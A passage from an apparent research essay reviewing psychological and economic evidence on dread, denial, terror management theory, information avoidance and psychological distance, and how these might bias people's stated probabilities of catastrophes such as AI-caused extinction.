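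Oster and colleagues consider whether mental symptoms might have confused participants. They reply that people with fairly mild signs also failed to revise their estimates. This has some force, though one of the studies that Klinowski and Paulsen cite suggests that awareness begins to fade before doctors can diagnose the disease. They also reply that confusion would not always push answers downward, but anosognosia, a lack of awareness of one's own symptoms, does.

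Age also weakens the case for dread as the explanation. The longer a person at risk stays well, the less likely she is to carry the gene. Oster and colleagues estimate that a person without symptoms has about a 45 percent chance of carrying it in her late thirties and 37 percent in her early forties. The participants' average age was about 42, so an answer of 40 percent from someone with few or no signs may be roughly correct. Most of the clear optimism comes from people with marked signs, whose brains the disease is most likely to have affected.

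The study is much better evidence that people would rather not know than that dread lowers the probabilities they state. Klinowski and Paulsen accept that the psychological account fits participants who do not carry the gene, and these participants also avoided the test. For the same reason, the probabilities stated by people with advanced signs are a poor guide to how a healthy person would estimate the chance of nuclear war or an AI catastrophe.

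### When one person's denial invites another's

So far, each person has balanced dread against error on their own. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models people whose fates depend on one another. The members of a group work on a joint project, and all of them see the same warning that it may be going badly. Each can accept the warning and stop investing effort, or explain it away, feel better and carry on. Since everyone has the same information, nobody can learn anything from a colleague's confidence, so if they all explain the warning away, herding cannot be the reason.

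Suppose a bank is buying bad loans. If an employee's colleagues ignore the warnings and keep buying, accepting the truth means accepting that they are ruining the bank, along with his job and his pension. Their denial makes the truth more painful, which gives him more reason to deny it too. Bénabou calls this Mutually Assured Delusion. The effect reverses when other people's overconfidence does good. If a football team's players ignore a gloomy forecast and train hard anyway, the team's prospects improve, and each player can face the forecast more easily.

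When delusion does harm, and members depend on one another enough, the same group can settle into shared realism or shared denial. Bénabou's condition for this is

(chance of bad news) × (value of the project if the news is good − its value if the news is bad) < (share of each member's payoff that depends on others) × (loss from carrying on if the news is bad).

Suppose the project is worth 1 if the news is good and −2 if it is bad, and bad news has a 20 percent chance. The left side of the condition is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the right side is 2 times the share of each member's payoff that depends on what the others do. The condition holds if that share is more than 30 percent. Denial can then sustain itself at some strengths of anticipatory feeling, but realism would sustain itself equally well if the group had started with it.

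Bénabou wrote that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market, and he relied on case studies and official inquiries. He cited a finding that managers in mortgage securitisation were more likely than property lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries, to buy a house at the peak of the bubble. These managers risked their own money, which suggests they believed what they were selling. The finding does not show that they picked up the belief from one another as the model describes.

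A town below a weak dam more closely resembles a shared catastrophe. If most residents deny the danger, they vote against repairs, and a resident who believes the engineers has to live with the expectation of a flood she cannot prevent. In Bénabou's model, denial spreads most easily where people share a fate and have few ways out, and he mentions global warming as an example. Human extinction fits this description even better, since nobody could leave. The model also implies that a worse possible outcome can push a realistic group into denial when its members' fates are this closely tied, but tends to lead people to abandon denial when their fates are less closely tied.

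In the simplified formula, the neighbours' denial spreads to the resident only if it makes the flood more dreadful to think about, which raises *D*, or makes her own accurate belief less useful, which lowers *k*. If their votes only make the flood more likely, raising *p* from 0.10 to 0.15, then with *D* = 0.4 and *k* = 5 her belief rises from 2 percent to 7, so their denial makes her more worried. A fall in *k* is easy to imagine, because her vote for repairs is worth less when her neighbours will outvote her. If *k* falls from 5 to 4 and *p* stays at 0.10, her belief falls from 2 percent to zero.

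How far this applies to AI depends on who could prevent the catastrophe. If prevention takes broad public support, a neighbour's denial matters as it does in the town. If a handful of companies and governments will decide, the neighbour's opinion changes little, and it is denial by the people in charge that would make the truth more painful. Bénabou extends his model to hierarchies and finds that subordinates tend to take on their leaders' realism or denial, because leaders' decisions affect them more than theirs affect the leaders. On that view, employees of an AI company have more reason than the public to share their executives' optimism.

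### High numbers need explaining too

For nearly everyone, frightened or not, a mistaken belief about extinction has only small personal consequences. If dread and small consequences were enough to push estimates towards zero, almost everyone who found extinction painful to think about would give a figure near zero. Many people do not, including some of the experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

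The theory can account for such people, but only with added assumptions. They may work on the problem, which would make accurate beliefs useful to them and their *k* large. They may feel little dread, or they may benefit from expecting the worst. In an example by Brunnermeier and Parker, an asset has a 75 percent chance of a good outcome. Once the market settles, 22 percent of investors bet against the asset and believe the chance is 38 percent, while the other 78 percent hold it and believe the chance is 82 percent. Each group overestimates the chance of the outcome that would pay it. Someone whose income or standing depends on warning about AI could have a similar motive for a high figure, and someone who owns shares in AI companies could have a motive for a low one without being afraid. Bénabou also raises the possibility that people hate disappointment more than they enjoy hope, which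 would distort their beliefs towards pessimism. He considers this less realistic, especially when the wait is long.

With this many adjustments available, the theory can fit almost any number after the fact. Someone who says 2 percent may have evidence that supports 10 percent and a dread that lowers it by 8 points, or may have evidence that supports 2 percent and no dread. Someone else who says 10 percent may be reporting the evidence accurately, or may have lowered an evidence-based 18 percent by 8 points, and so be in denial despite giving a number five times as high. The formula has two unknowns for each person, the probability that the evidence supports and the size of the shift, and the stated probability is only the difference between them.

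The theory also has no place for fear that raises an estimate. In the formula, more dread can only lower a belief.

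## Death reminders and the denial of personal vulnerability

The economists' models do not specify when a frightened person would change a belief. Terror management theory, a theory in social psychology about how people live with the knowledge that they will die, is more precise. Its founders claim that people deny their vulnerability to death while consciously thinking about it, and turn to other defences once their attention moves elsewhere. Anyone answering a survey question about human extinction is thinking about death at that moment, so the claim applies directly to the probabilities people state.

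The theory grew out of the work of the cultural anthropologist Ernest Becker, who argued in *The Denial of Death* (1973) that the fear and denial of death are the source of all human activity. In 1986 the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned this thesis into a testable theory. They argue that people, like other animals, want to survive, but also know that they will die, and that this knowledge would terrify them if their culture did not protect them. A culture offers a worldview, meaning shared beliefs about what the world is like and how one should live, and people who live up to it gain self-esteem. It also promises immortality, either literal, as in an afterlife, or symbolic, through something people belong to or have made that outlasts them, such as a family, a nation or a book. Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues, who published the first experimental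 test in 1989, wrote that this protection needs continual bolstering because people see reminders of death whenever they open a newspaper.

### From a conscious thought to a defence

Experimenters usually remind people of death by asking them to write briefly about how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what will happen to them as they die. Psychologists call the resulting state mortality salience. A control group answers the same questions about something unpleasant but not fatal, such as dental pain.

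Most of these experiments then measured how strongly participants defended their worldview, for instance by how much more favourably they rated the writer of a patriotic essay than the writer of an unpatriotic one. The theory's founders found that death reminders strengthened this defence mainly when a distracting task separated the reminder from the essays. *A dual-process model of defense against conscious and unconscious death-related thoughts* (1999) explains the delay by proposing that people defend themselves in two stages.

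1. While a person is consciously thinking of death, she uses proximal defences. She pushes the thought out of her mind, or she pushes death itself into the distant future by denying that she is vulnerable.
2. Her attention moves on, but the thought of death stays close to the surface and comes back easily.
3. While it stays there, she uses distal defences. She holds more firmly to her worldview and tries harder to see herself as a valuable person. None of this has any logical connection with dying.
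4. If the thought returns to consciousness, the proximal defences start again.

Proximal defences have to make sense to the people using them, because those people are paying attention. A smoker may recall a grandfather who smoked until he was ninety. A popular account quoted on the reading site 1000Kitap sums up the attitude as "Not me, not now". *Proximal and Distal Defense*, a short summary of the theory published by its founders in 2000, states that people distort their beliefs so that those beliefs logically imply they have many years left to live.

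Only the proximal defences change people's beliefs about how soon or how probably they will die. The distal defences concern patriotism, self-esteem and similar matters, and researchers extended them to the wish to seem different from animals in *I am not an animal* (2001). Neither reproducing the patriotism effect nor failing to reproduce it would therefore show whether frightened people underrate their own risk.

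Pushing death into the future can also lower a person's stated probability of catastrophe by a given date without changing their stated probability that it ever happens. Suppose a man thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will eventually kill everyone, most probably in the 2030s. If he copes by moving the date to the 2090s, his answer to "How likely is this by 2040?" drops to almost nothing, while his answer to "How likely is this ever?" stays at 20 percent. A survey that asked about only one deadline would miss the difference.

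### Experiments on denied vulnerability

The most direct test of the sequence is an experiment that Greenberg, Jamie Arndt and colleagues published in 2000. Participants answered questions about either their own death or another topic. The researchers led them to believe either that emotional people live longer or that they die younger, and asked them how emotional they were. People asked straight after the death reminder tended to claim whichever temperament went with a long life. Those asked after a delay with a distracting task did not, and they defended their worldview instead.

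As in Kunda's experiment with extraverts, people adjusted a vague description of themselves that they could easily support with memories. A participant who said she was rather unemotional implied that she would live long, but nobody asked her for a probability.

Maxfield, Solomon and colleagues (2010), in *Mortality Salience Effects on the Life Expectancy Estimates of Older Adults*, asked for a numerical estimate. They gave questionnaires to people aged 57 to 87 attending a lecture series, and 134 returned them. Participants first completed a scale of neuroticism, a general sensitivity to fear and anxiety. Then 73 answered the usual questions about death, and 61 answered matching questions about intense pain. After two longer questionnaires on mood and self-esteem, everyone answered the question "To what age do you expect to live?"

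Overall, people's estimates of how long they would live were slightly shorter after the reminder, but the difference could easily be chance. The reminder had no effect on participants aged 73 or older. Among younger participants, those low in neuroticism expected about six fewer years of life after the reminder than similar people in the control group, and those high in neuroticism expected about eight more.

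Maxfield and colleagues had predicted that anxious people would give longer estimates, and they read the result as denial, but it supports that reading only weakly. The finding depends on dividing 134 people by both age and personality, and small subgroups often differ by chance. The timing also doesn't fit the theory, because the mood and self-esteem questionnaires delayed and distracted participants, after which distal defences should have taken over. It is also unclear which answers were distorted. In the control group, the anxious participants expected to die roughly nine years sooner than the calm ones. The reminder brought their answers close to what calm people said without one, so it may have corrected excessive pessimism.

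*From terror to joy* (2007) notes that reminders of death tend to produce little or no emotional response, which is puzzling if the purpose of denial is to relieve distress. In its three experiments, compared with people who had thought about dental pain, those who had thought about death gave more weight to positive emotion when they judged how similar words were, and positive information came to mind more readily. They may cope so quickly that they never feel the dread. That would make avoidance hard to detect in a survey, because people who cope this way and people who were never afraid could both honestly report feeling calm.

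### A defence that can also raise the estimate

Terror management theory's founders also count resolving to live more healthily as a proximal defence. A person who thinks of death may decide to exercise, and believing that this will help her live longer makes death seem more distant. She need not deny the danger, and may even have to accept it to change her habits.

Pyszczynski, Lockett and colleagues (2021) applied the theory to a real threat in *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic*. They describe several claims as proximal defences: that the virus was no worse than seasonal flu, that it killed only people who were already frail, and that hospitals inflated the death figures for money. They also count hand washing, masks and social distancing as proximal defences, and cite surveys in which 92 percent of people had followed the official guidelines to at least some extent. In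 their view, fear of death drives people's attitudes to the virus whether they consciously regard it as a major threat or a minor inconvenience.

That breadth makes the theory a poor guide to any one person's estimate. If fear explains both why one person calls the danger tiny and why another calls it grave, knowing that someone is afraid doesn't help an observer predict which they will say. Pyszczynski and colleagues also report that American conservatives saw the virus as much less dangerous than liberals did. Political loyalty and trust in scientists could produce that gap without any difference in fear. The theory's founders reply that thoughts of death make people cling harder to their political worldview. This is a claim about distal defence, so it depends on the experiments that later researchers have struggled to repeat.

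### The replication record

For a long time the evidence for worldview defence looked very strong. A 2010 meta-analysis of the published studies found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, about 71 percent of the time a randomly chosen person who had been thinking about death would show more of the predicted attitude than a randomly chosen person who had not.

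Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, tried to reproduce a classic 1994 experiment in 21 American laboratories with about 2,200 participants. People imagined either their own death or watching television, then rated the writers of essays for and against the United States. About half the laboratories followed a procedure developed with several of the original researchers and other experts, and the rest designed their own from the published article. Neither group reproduced the original effect, in which people who had thought about death more strongly preferred the pro-American writer. After exclusions, the final 2022 version kept about 1,550 participants in 17 laboratories. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, give its overall result as 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. With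 a difference of 0.07, a randomly chosen person who had thought about death would show a stronger preference for the pro-American writer than one who had thought about television only 52 percent of the time.

Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, who support the theory, argued in 2020 that the project had departed from its preregistered plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 participants in each condition at every laboratory. When they included only laboratories that met this minimum, they found a significant effect in the original direction. Hoogeveen and colleagues then reanalysed the data under 45 combinations of exclusion rules, varying the minimum size of a laboratory and whether to include only white, American-born participants who identified strongly with their country. They used Bayesian methods, which can provide evidence for the absence of an effect as well as its presence,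 and found evidence against an effect under most of the combinations. The strictest rules left as few as 224 participants, too few to support a firm conclusion either way.

An objection about timing is harder to answer by reanalyzing the data. According to Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019), at least one original author said they would not have run the study between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, when essays about America may have meant something unusual to the participants. Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022) avoid part of this problem in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*. They tested 101 students in Norway in 2015, with essays about Norway, and later 784 Americans online. Neither experiment showed the effect on patriotism, and the researchers did not find the changes they had predicted in generosity, attachment to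 one's own group or the body's stress responses. If the online sample was split evenly between two groups, it had a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, but it could easily have missed one of 0.07.

Publication bias can explain why hundreds of successful studies came before these failures. In a 2025 review of more than 800 studies, Chen and colleagues found an average of about 28 people per group. With groups that small, a difference has to reach about 0.54 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals print mainly significant results, readers will see mainly large effects even when the true effect is close to zero.

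Chen and colleagues and their critics disagree about how much remains after correcting for this. *R.I.P Terror Management*, a hostile Replication Index blog post that reanalyses their data, describes the methods they used. One method, which extrapolates from small studies to an imaginary study with no sampling error, gave an effect slightly below zero, between −0.20 and −0.03. Other methods still found a positive effect. Two more estimated that an exact repeat of a significant study would succeed only 19 to 25 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that "there must be some nonzero underlying effects" among the studies. *R.I.P Terror Management* replies that the data are also compatible with every significant result being a false positive. But its best estimate of the share of false positives is 43 percent, with a range from 20 to 100, so it shows that the literature cannot exclude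 the worst case, which is far from proving it. Both sides agree that most of the studies would fail if repeated at their original size. Chen and colleagues recommend 200 people per group, which would give a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 but would usually miss one of 0.07.

All of these projects concern worldview defence. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested an earlier step, whether writing about death makes thoughts of death easier to call up. In this format, researchers fix their plan before collecting data, so they cannot choose the analysis that best supports the hypothesis. The 3,447 students, from 22 laboratories in 11 countries, wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Some then went straight to a word task, while others first read an article about a renovated hotel. In one version of the task, they filled gaps in words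 such as COFF _ _, which can become "coffee" or "coffin".

Participants who wrote about death produced on average 0.17 more death-related words out of a possible six, or about one extra word for every six people. Students who skipped the hotel article produced 0.2 more than those who read it. A second task, in which participants built words from a set of letters, gave smaller differences in the same directions. Rife and colleagues point out that data collection ran for about a year from spring 2020, when the pandemic had put death on many people's minds.

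The best-supported part of the theory is therefore that people can be led to think about death, which would also be true of other topics. The delay result counts against the first half of the proximal stage. If people suppressed thoughts of death at once, death words should have been least common right after the writing task, but they were most common then. An older meta-analysis found the opposite pattern, but none of the studies it drew on were preregistered.

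The other half of the proximal stage, denial of vulnerability, could still occur, since someone who cannot banish the thought of death has more reason to tell herself that it is far off. But Many Labs 4 and the Norwegian team measured attitudes, Rife and colleagues counted words, and none of them asked participants how likely they were to die. Their large preregistered studies therefore don't show whether a reminder lowers that estimate. A simple experiment could test this. Researchers would remind half the participants of death, then ask everyone for the chance that they will die before 75, some at once and others after a distraction. The theory predicts lower answers from the reminded group only when the question comes at once.

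The theory's defenders still distinguish between the stages. *Crisis conformity as affiliation defense under mortality salience* treats faulty methods as a possible cause of the failed replications, and measures people's responses immediately after a reminder of crisis. People conformed more to others, and this seemed to reduce their worry about death. If so, a frightened person may move towards the beliefs of the people around her, and her estimate of the probability of catastrophe would rise if they are anxious and fall if they are calm.

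### One's own death and everyone's

Human extinction within a person's lifetime would include his own death, so the proximal defences should apply to it. It would also destroy what the distal defences rely on, because a man who takes comfort in his grandchildren, his country or his published work can't do so if he expects everyone to die. The theory therefore implies that people have an extra reason to resist predictions of extinction, unless they expect to survive death in some other way.

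Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) reported five studies of how people respond to predictions of human extinction in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*. In the first two, participants read an article forecasting that humanity would die out, and firm believers in an immortal soul resisted the forecast less than non-believers did. Lifshin, quoted in PsyPost, explained that such an article threatens non-believers because it undermines their sense of immortality. In the other three studies, thoughts of symbolic immortality made believers in a soul more resistant to scientific evidence that humanity would end.

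The first two studies have an obvious alternative explanation. Many religions teach that the world will end, so believers may find an article saying so more plausible whether or not it frightens them. Kunda's objection about prior beliefs applies here too. The last three studies are more persuasive because thinking about symbolic immortality changed the responses of people who all believed in a soul. Even so, resisting an article is different from stating a low probability, because a reader may reject the article's argument without changing her own estimate of the probability.

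DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) describes a survey in which a third of Americans felt that the world would end in their lifetimes. According to the UCI School of Social Ecology, respondents who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it perceived more risk from global threats and supported more extreme action against them. Those who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support prevention. A person who expects salvation afterwards can give a high probability of catastrophe without much dread, which fits Lifshin's results. But such respondents may mean something quite different by "the end of the world" than a forecaster estimating human extinction does, so the survey result can't be used to check anyone's estimate of the risk from AI.

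Researchers could separate people's fear for themselves from their fear of losing everything that would outlast them by asking about later dates. A 70-year-old woman would not live to see human extinction in 2140, so she has no personal vulnerability to deny. If people her age still gave lower probabilities for that date after being prompted to think about their grandchildren, the likelier cause would be fear of losing symbolic immortality. If the prompt lowered only their probabilities for the next ten years, the likelier cause would be fear of their own deaths.

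## Avoiding information that would raise the estimate

Terror management theory describes how people respond to a frightening thought once they have it. People can also avoid having the thought, for instance by not opening a report that would prompt it. Psychologists and economists call this information avoidance. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, apply the term only when a person knows the information is available and would pass it up even if getting it took no money, time or effort. Someone who has never heard of a report on AI risk is therefore not avoiding it, and neither is someone who would read it if she had time.

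Most information takes some time to absorb, so observers rarely know whether that is the real reason someone avoids it. The neighbour who leaves an alarming article unopened may simply be busy. Golman and colleagues add that people may use the time required as an excuse, even to themselves. Some experimenters therefore make participants give up money to avoid information. Ganguly and Tasoff, whose study the review describes, offered participants tests for two incurable herpes viruses. To avoid learning the result, 5 percent were willing to give up $10 for type 1 and 16 percent for type 2, which most participants considered more serious.

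Outside the laboratory, fear may explain only a small part of what looks like avoidance. Sullivan and others surveyed more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18 percent never went back for the result. Only 23 percent of this group, or about 4 percent of everyone tested, said they were afraid of the result.

### Avoiding what one has already heard

People can still avoid the implications of information after they receive it. Golman and colleagues also count inattention, biased interpretation and forgetting as forms of avoidance.

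Brock and Balloun studied inattention in 1967 by playing people speeches masked by static, which listeners could clear by pressing a button. Smokers were more eager to clear a speech that denied a link between smoking and cancer than one that supported it, and non-smokers showed the opposite preference.

As evidence of biased interpretation, the review cites a 2016 experiment by Sunstein and others, who gave people one forecast of how much the United States would warm by 2100 and then a second that was better or worse. People who doubted climate change lowered their estimates after a better forecast but did not raise them after a worse one. Firm believers in climate change responded more strongly to the worse forecast, although more warming would be bad for them too. Both groups seem to have favoured whatever fitted their existing opinion, rather than good news. Someone who has told his friends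 for years that AI risk is nonsense may dismiss a worrying report for the same reason, without being frightened by it.

Shu and Gino gave participants a chance to overstate their results on a paid task. Those who cheated remembered fewer items from a moral code, even when the experimenters paid for accurate recall. Similarly, someone might read a worrying argument about AI in spring, forget its details by autumn, and return to their old estimate.

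### Investors who look away

Researchers call it the ostrich effect when people avoid news they expect to be bad. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi tested for it in *The ostrich effect* (2009), using records of investors checking their accounts online. The records covered Swedish state pension accounts from 2002 to 2004 and accounts at the American fund company Vanguard from 2006 to 2008. When the share index was 1 percent higher relative to its average over the previous four days, 120 to 140 more Swedes checked their accounts, just over 1 percent of a normal day's total. Vanguard had 18,000 to 23,000 extra logins, an increase of about 5 percent.

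Because people also log in to buy and sell, Karlsson and colleagues subtracted trades from the Swedish figures and controlled for the volume of share trading in the American ones. Newspapers might also prompt people to check their accounts by writing more about shares when prices rise, but the researchers knew of no evidence that newspapers do this.

In the paper's model, an investor who already expects a loss because she has heard that the market fell is hurt more if she looks at the figure. If she doesn't look, she gets used to the loss more slowly, and part of it hurts again when she finally learns the figure. Suppose that looking causes her 15 units of distress, after which she has adjusted, while not looking causes her 10 units now and more later. Not looking is better for her if the later distress is 2 units, for a total of 12, but worse if it is 8, for a total of 18.

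In this model, she eventually learns the figure whatever she does. A man who ignores a report on human extinction may never have to learn what it says, so he avoids the 5 units and loses nothing later. If only his feelings counted, and suspense did not trouble him, he would always do better to ignore the report.

In *Financial Attention* (2015), Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 100,000 Vanguard retirement accounts through 2007 and 2008. Logins were 9.5 percent lower on the day after a market decline. The median investor logged in on 36 days in those two years and traded on one, so most people were not logging in to trade. Investors who avoided bad news in 2007 tended to avoid it again in 2008, which suggests a stable trait. Investors who held only bonds checked their accounts more often when shares fell, perhaps because the fall made their choice look wise.

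The World Economic Forum's *What is the 'ostrich effect'* (2018) describes a similar pattern in bank accounts, where logins jump once a balance rises above zero. In a 2025 field study, Loewenstein, Stewart and their co-authors found that investors also pay disproportionate attention to good news they already know about their shares.

All these records show when people look, but not what they believe. An investor who does not check her account after a bad week knows roughly what the market has done and may estimate her losses quite well. She avoids seeing the number, but doing so may not change her estimate at all.

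### A national oil shortage

Shepherd and Kay, in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, studied a threat that a whole country would share. They first asked 163 Americans how complex the management of natural resources seemed to them. Some participants then read that the United States had 240 years of recoverable oil left, and others that it had only 40. All participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I would rather not know just how bad it is".

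Overall, the 40-year deadline did not make people more inclined to avoid the subject. It seemed to do so among those who found the subject complex, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Those who found it simple were slightly less inclined to avoid it when given the deadline, though this could easily be chance.

Shepherd and Kay think people who do not understand an issue come to depend on the government to handle it, so they trust the government more and then avoid anything that might shake this trust. In another of their experiments, 48 students read about two experimental energy technologies. Those who read a description full of jargon had more trust in Canadian agencies to manage the technologies than those who read a plain one (6.3 against 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 9).

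Most people find AI hard to understand, so they might likewise trust regulators or the companies to handle it. That trust could lower their estimates directly, since people have reason to think a disaster less likely if they believe somebody competent is dealing with the danger. The oil experiment is weak evidence for this, because participants only reported a wish not to know. Nobody offered them a real article to turn down or asked them for a probability.

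### When skipping reports lowers the estimate

Suppose that 1,000 people each come across a report about a different threat. Each person initially gives their threat a 5 percent chance of being real, and 50 of the threats are real, so these estimates are right on average. A report is alarming with probability 0.8 if the threat is real and 0.2 if it is not. Alarming reports therefore appear for 40 of the 50 real threats and 190 of the 950 others. Someone who reads an alarming report should raise their estimate to 40 in 230, or 17.4 percent. The other 770 reports are reassuring, and 10 of them concern real threats, so their readers should lower their estimates to 1.3 percent.

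The average estimate is 5 percent whether everybody reads or nobody does, because the rises and falls among readers cancel out. Ignorance alone leaves people unable to tell real threats from false ones, but it does not push their estimates in either direction.

Now suppose that people can sense from the headline which way a report leans and read only the reassuring ones. The 770 readers say 1.3 percent, and the 230 who skipped an alarming report still say 5 percent. The average falls to about 2.2 percent, less than half the 5 percent it should be. The readers interpreted their reports correctly, but the 230 did not ask themselves why they skipped theirs. Since they sensed that it was alarming, they should have moved to 17.4 percent without opening it. The average falls less if people are worse at guessing what a report contains. If they guess wrong a quarter of the time, it falls only to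 about 3.6 percent.

In this example, the lowest answers, 1.3 percent, come from people who read a reassuring report and drew the right conclusion. People who avoided a frightening report say 5 percent. The two groups merge when each person comes across many reports on the same threat. A woman who reads three independent reassuring reports and skips every alarming one will go from 5 percent to less than 0.1 percent, and she can cite three sound sources for her figure.

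The calculation also depends on people's starting estimates being right on average. Someone who has never heard the arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe may start near zero, because nothing like it has happened before. If the evidence supports a higher figure, their estimate will stay too low as long as they don't know about that evidence, whether they avoid the subject or have just never come across it.

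People can also avoid information when their estimate is high. Persoskie, Ferrer and Klein, whom Golman and colleagues cite, found that people over fifty who worried more about getting cancer were more likely to avoid the doctor, and that the link was stronger among those who thought cancer likely. Women whose breast cancer symptoms are getting worse wait longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms are steady or disappearing. These people avoid information because they suspect the worst. They might give quite a high probability if asked, unlike the untested people at risk of Huntington's disease, who gave hopeful numbers.

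### Compulsive monitoring

Some people do the opposite and check for news of a threat far more often than is useful to them. The Vanguard investors did something like this in late 2008. The ostrich effect held for ordinary bad days, but after the market fell more than about 3 percent in a day, investors logged in more than they did after a day without change, although they must have expected bad news. Sicherman and colleagues suggest that they were considering whether to move their money, or were just curious.

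Individuals also differ. Loewenstein, Seppi and colleagues divided investors into "ostriches" and "anti-ostriches" in *The Ostrich Effect*, an early summary of the same research. Gherzi and Stewart (2014) looked for the ostrich effect in a new sample of active online investors, and Sicherman and colleagues call the results mixed.

Monitoring can bias an estimate upwards in the same way that avoidance biases it downwards. If the 230 people with alarming reports read them and the other 770 do not read theirs, the average estimate rises from 5 to about 7.9 percent. Counting the same evidence more than once has a larger effect. Suppose a woman who starts at 5 percent finds one alarming report retold on three news sites and takes the stories for three independent reports. Her estimate will reach 77 percent, when it should have stopped at 17.4. Frequent checking may disturb her sleep, but it will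 not distort her estimate if she reads everything on the subject, alarming or not, and counts each piece of evidence once.

People seem more willing to learn about a risk when they can do something about it. When Yaniv, Benador and Sagi asked people whether they would take a genetic test, 80 to 93 percent said yes if the disease was treatable, compared with 33 to 47 percent if it was not. Ferrer and colleagues found that people who expected to be devastated by news of a high risk wanted to hear it less, except when they believed they could reduce the risk. Both findings are consistent with Lazarus's claim that people turn to managing their feelings when they cannot change the situation.

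Distraction also makes it easier to avoid information. In an experiment by Falk and Zimmermann, people were more inclined to avoid learning whether they would receive electric shocks if they could play a quiz game in the meantime. Prominent news makes distraction harder. In the Vanguard data, each additional front-page story about the stock market in the *New York Times* or *Wall Street Journal* was associated with about 4 percent more logins.

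Not knowing can be painful, which gives some people a reason to keep checking. Smith and others followed patients who had had bowel operations. Those whose operation was permanent grew happier over six months, until they were about as happy as the general population, while those whose operation might be reversible grew steadily unhappier. The patients were not avoiding information, but their experience suggests that people who avoid learning about a threat they still suspect may be worse off in the long run.

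According to these findings, an AI safety researcher has more reason to follow the subject than a bus driver who sees nothing he could do about it. If the driver reads little about AI, and mostly cheerful stories about new products, he will give a lower estimate than the researcher. But their estimates would probably differ anyway, because people who think the risk is high are more likely to go into AI safety.

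### Avoiding the news, and news about AI

Jim Egan, lead author of the Reuters Institute's yearly survey of news audiences in 48 markets, reports in the institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that 42 percent of people sometimes or often avoid the news. That is up from 29 percent in 2017 but barely changed in the past year. His colleague Mitali Mukherjee calls news avoidance as much an attitude as a behaviour, so the 42 percent may include people who still see plenty of news.

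Singh's *Why 40% of people are avoiding news worldwide* (2026) summarises the reasons people gave in the 2025 survey: 39 percent mentioned the effect on their mood, 31 percent the exhausting amount of news, and 30 percent too much coverage of war. In Spain, where 37 percent avoid the news, a lack of interest in it makes avoidance 2.5 times as likely (University of Navarra, *News avoidance*, 2026). Interest is also falling more widely, by 13 percentage points since 2021 (Reuters Institute, *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report*, 2026).

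General news avoidance is weak evidence about how people estimate AI risk. A man who stops following the news because of the wars will miss both alarming and reassuring stories about AI, so his estimate will stay where it was. The estimate would fall if he still saw advertisements and enthusiastic videos about AI and did not allow for their slant.

There is little evidence on whether people avoid information about AI risk in particular, and much of it consists of accusations. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts people's arguments about AI risk. Six speakers blamed complacency and denial for delaying work on AI safety, and their arguments included the claim that researchers and institutions deny the risks or keep quiet about them because the risks are unsettling. Two others attributed public fear to a century of fiction about robot takeovers. Such claims about other people's motives must be tested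 before they count as evidence of avoidance or exaggerated fear.

Studies of everyday worries about AI suggest that people monitor the risks more than they avoid learning about them. *Dynamic pathways in the development of university students' AI literacy* cites research in which students who were anxious about AI paid more attention to its risks. *Attitudes towards AI counseling* cites a link between paying attention to AI content and seeing a greater risk of losing one's job to AI, though either could cause the other. Students and workers can respond to these worries by learning to use the tools or choosing another career, so they have a practical reason to seek information. They might still decline a free two-page summary of the case that AI could end humanity, and researchers would have to offer them one to find out.

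## Treating a threat as distant, or denying it to excuse oneself

Someone who knows about a threat can still think of it as something that will happen later, elsewhere or to other people. Psychologists call this psychological distance, and writers on climate change have long blamed it for weak public action. Some have also suspected that people deny climate change to excuse their own flights and large cars. Either habit could lower the probability a person states for a catastrophe. Researchers have tested both mainly on climate change, where neither has explained much.

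### Not here, not now, not certain

Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2021), in *Construal-level theory and psychological distancing*, trace the idea of psychological distance to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who held that people experience only the here and now, and that everything else lies at some mental distance. Climate researchers mostly use a version from construal level theory, which Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman set out in 2010. In this theory, people form a mental picture, or construal, of things they are not experiencing, and the picture is more abstract the further away the thing seems. In Wang and colleagues' example, someone invited to a protest a year away considers how much she cares about the cause, but if the protest is tomorrow, she wonders whether the location is convenient.

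The theory describes four dimensions of distance: time, place, social relation (whether a thing happens to oneself or to others) and likelihood, which it calls hypothetical distance. These tend to go together, so an event in the far future also feels less certain. If the theory is right, someone who pictures an AI takeover happening in a later century can easily come to see it as unlikely, and may state a low probability without weighing any argument.

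Wang and colleagues suggest that treating a threat as distant may also be a defence, because it could reduce distress, thoughts of death and guilt. Someone who needs this defence might then react badly to news that the threat is close and, in the extreme case, deny that it exists.

People have fewer ways to treat extinction as distant than they have with climate change. Extinction would happen everywhere and to everyone, so they can only see it as far off in time or as unlikely. Seeing it as unlikely is an awkward explanation for a low stated probability, because Trope and Liberman's definition of psychological distance, which *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* quotes, includes the distinction "between probable and improbable events". If people who feel hypothetically far from an AI catastrophe also give it a low probability, a researcher has measured nearly the same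 thing twice. Many climate questionnaires have this problem. One widely used set of questions includes the statement "I am uncertain that climate change is really happening", and researchers often average such answers with answers about time and place.

### How near climate change seems

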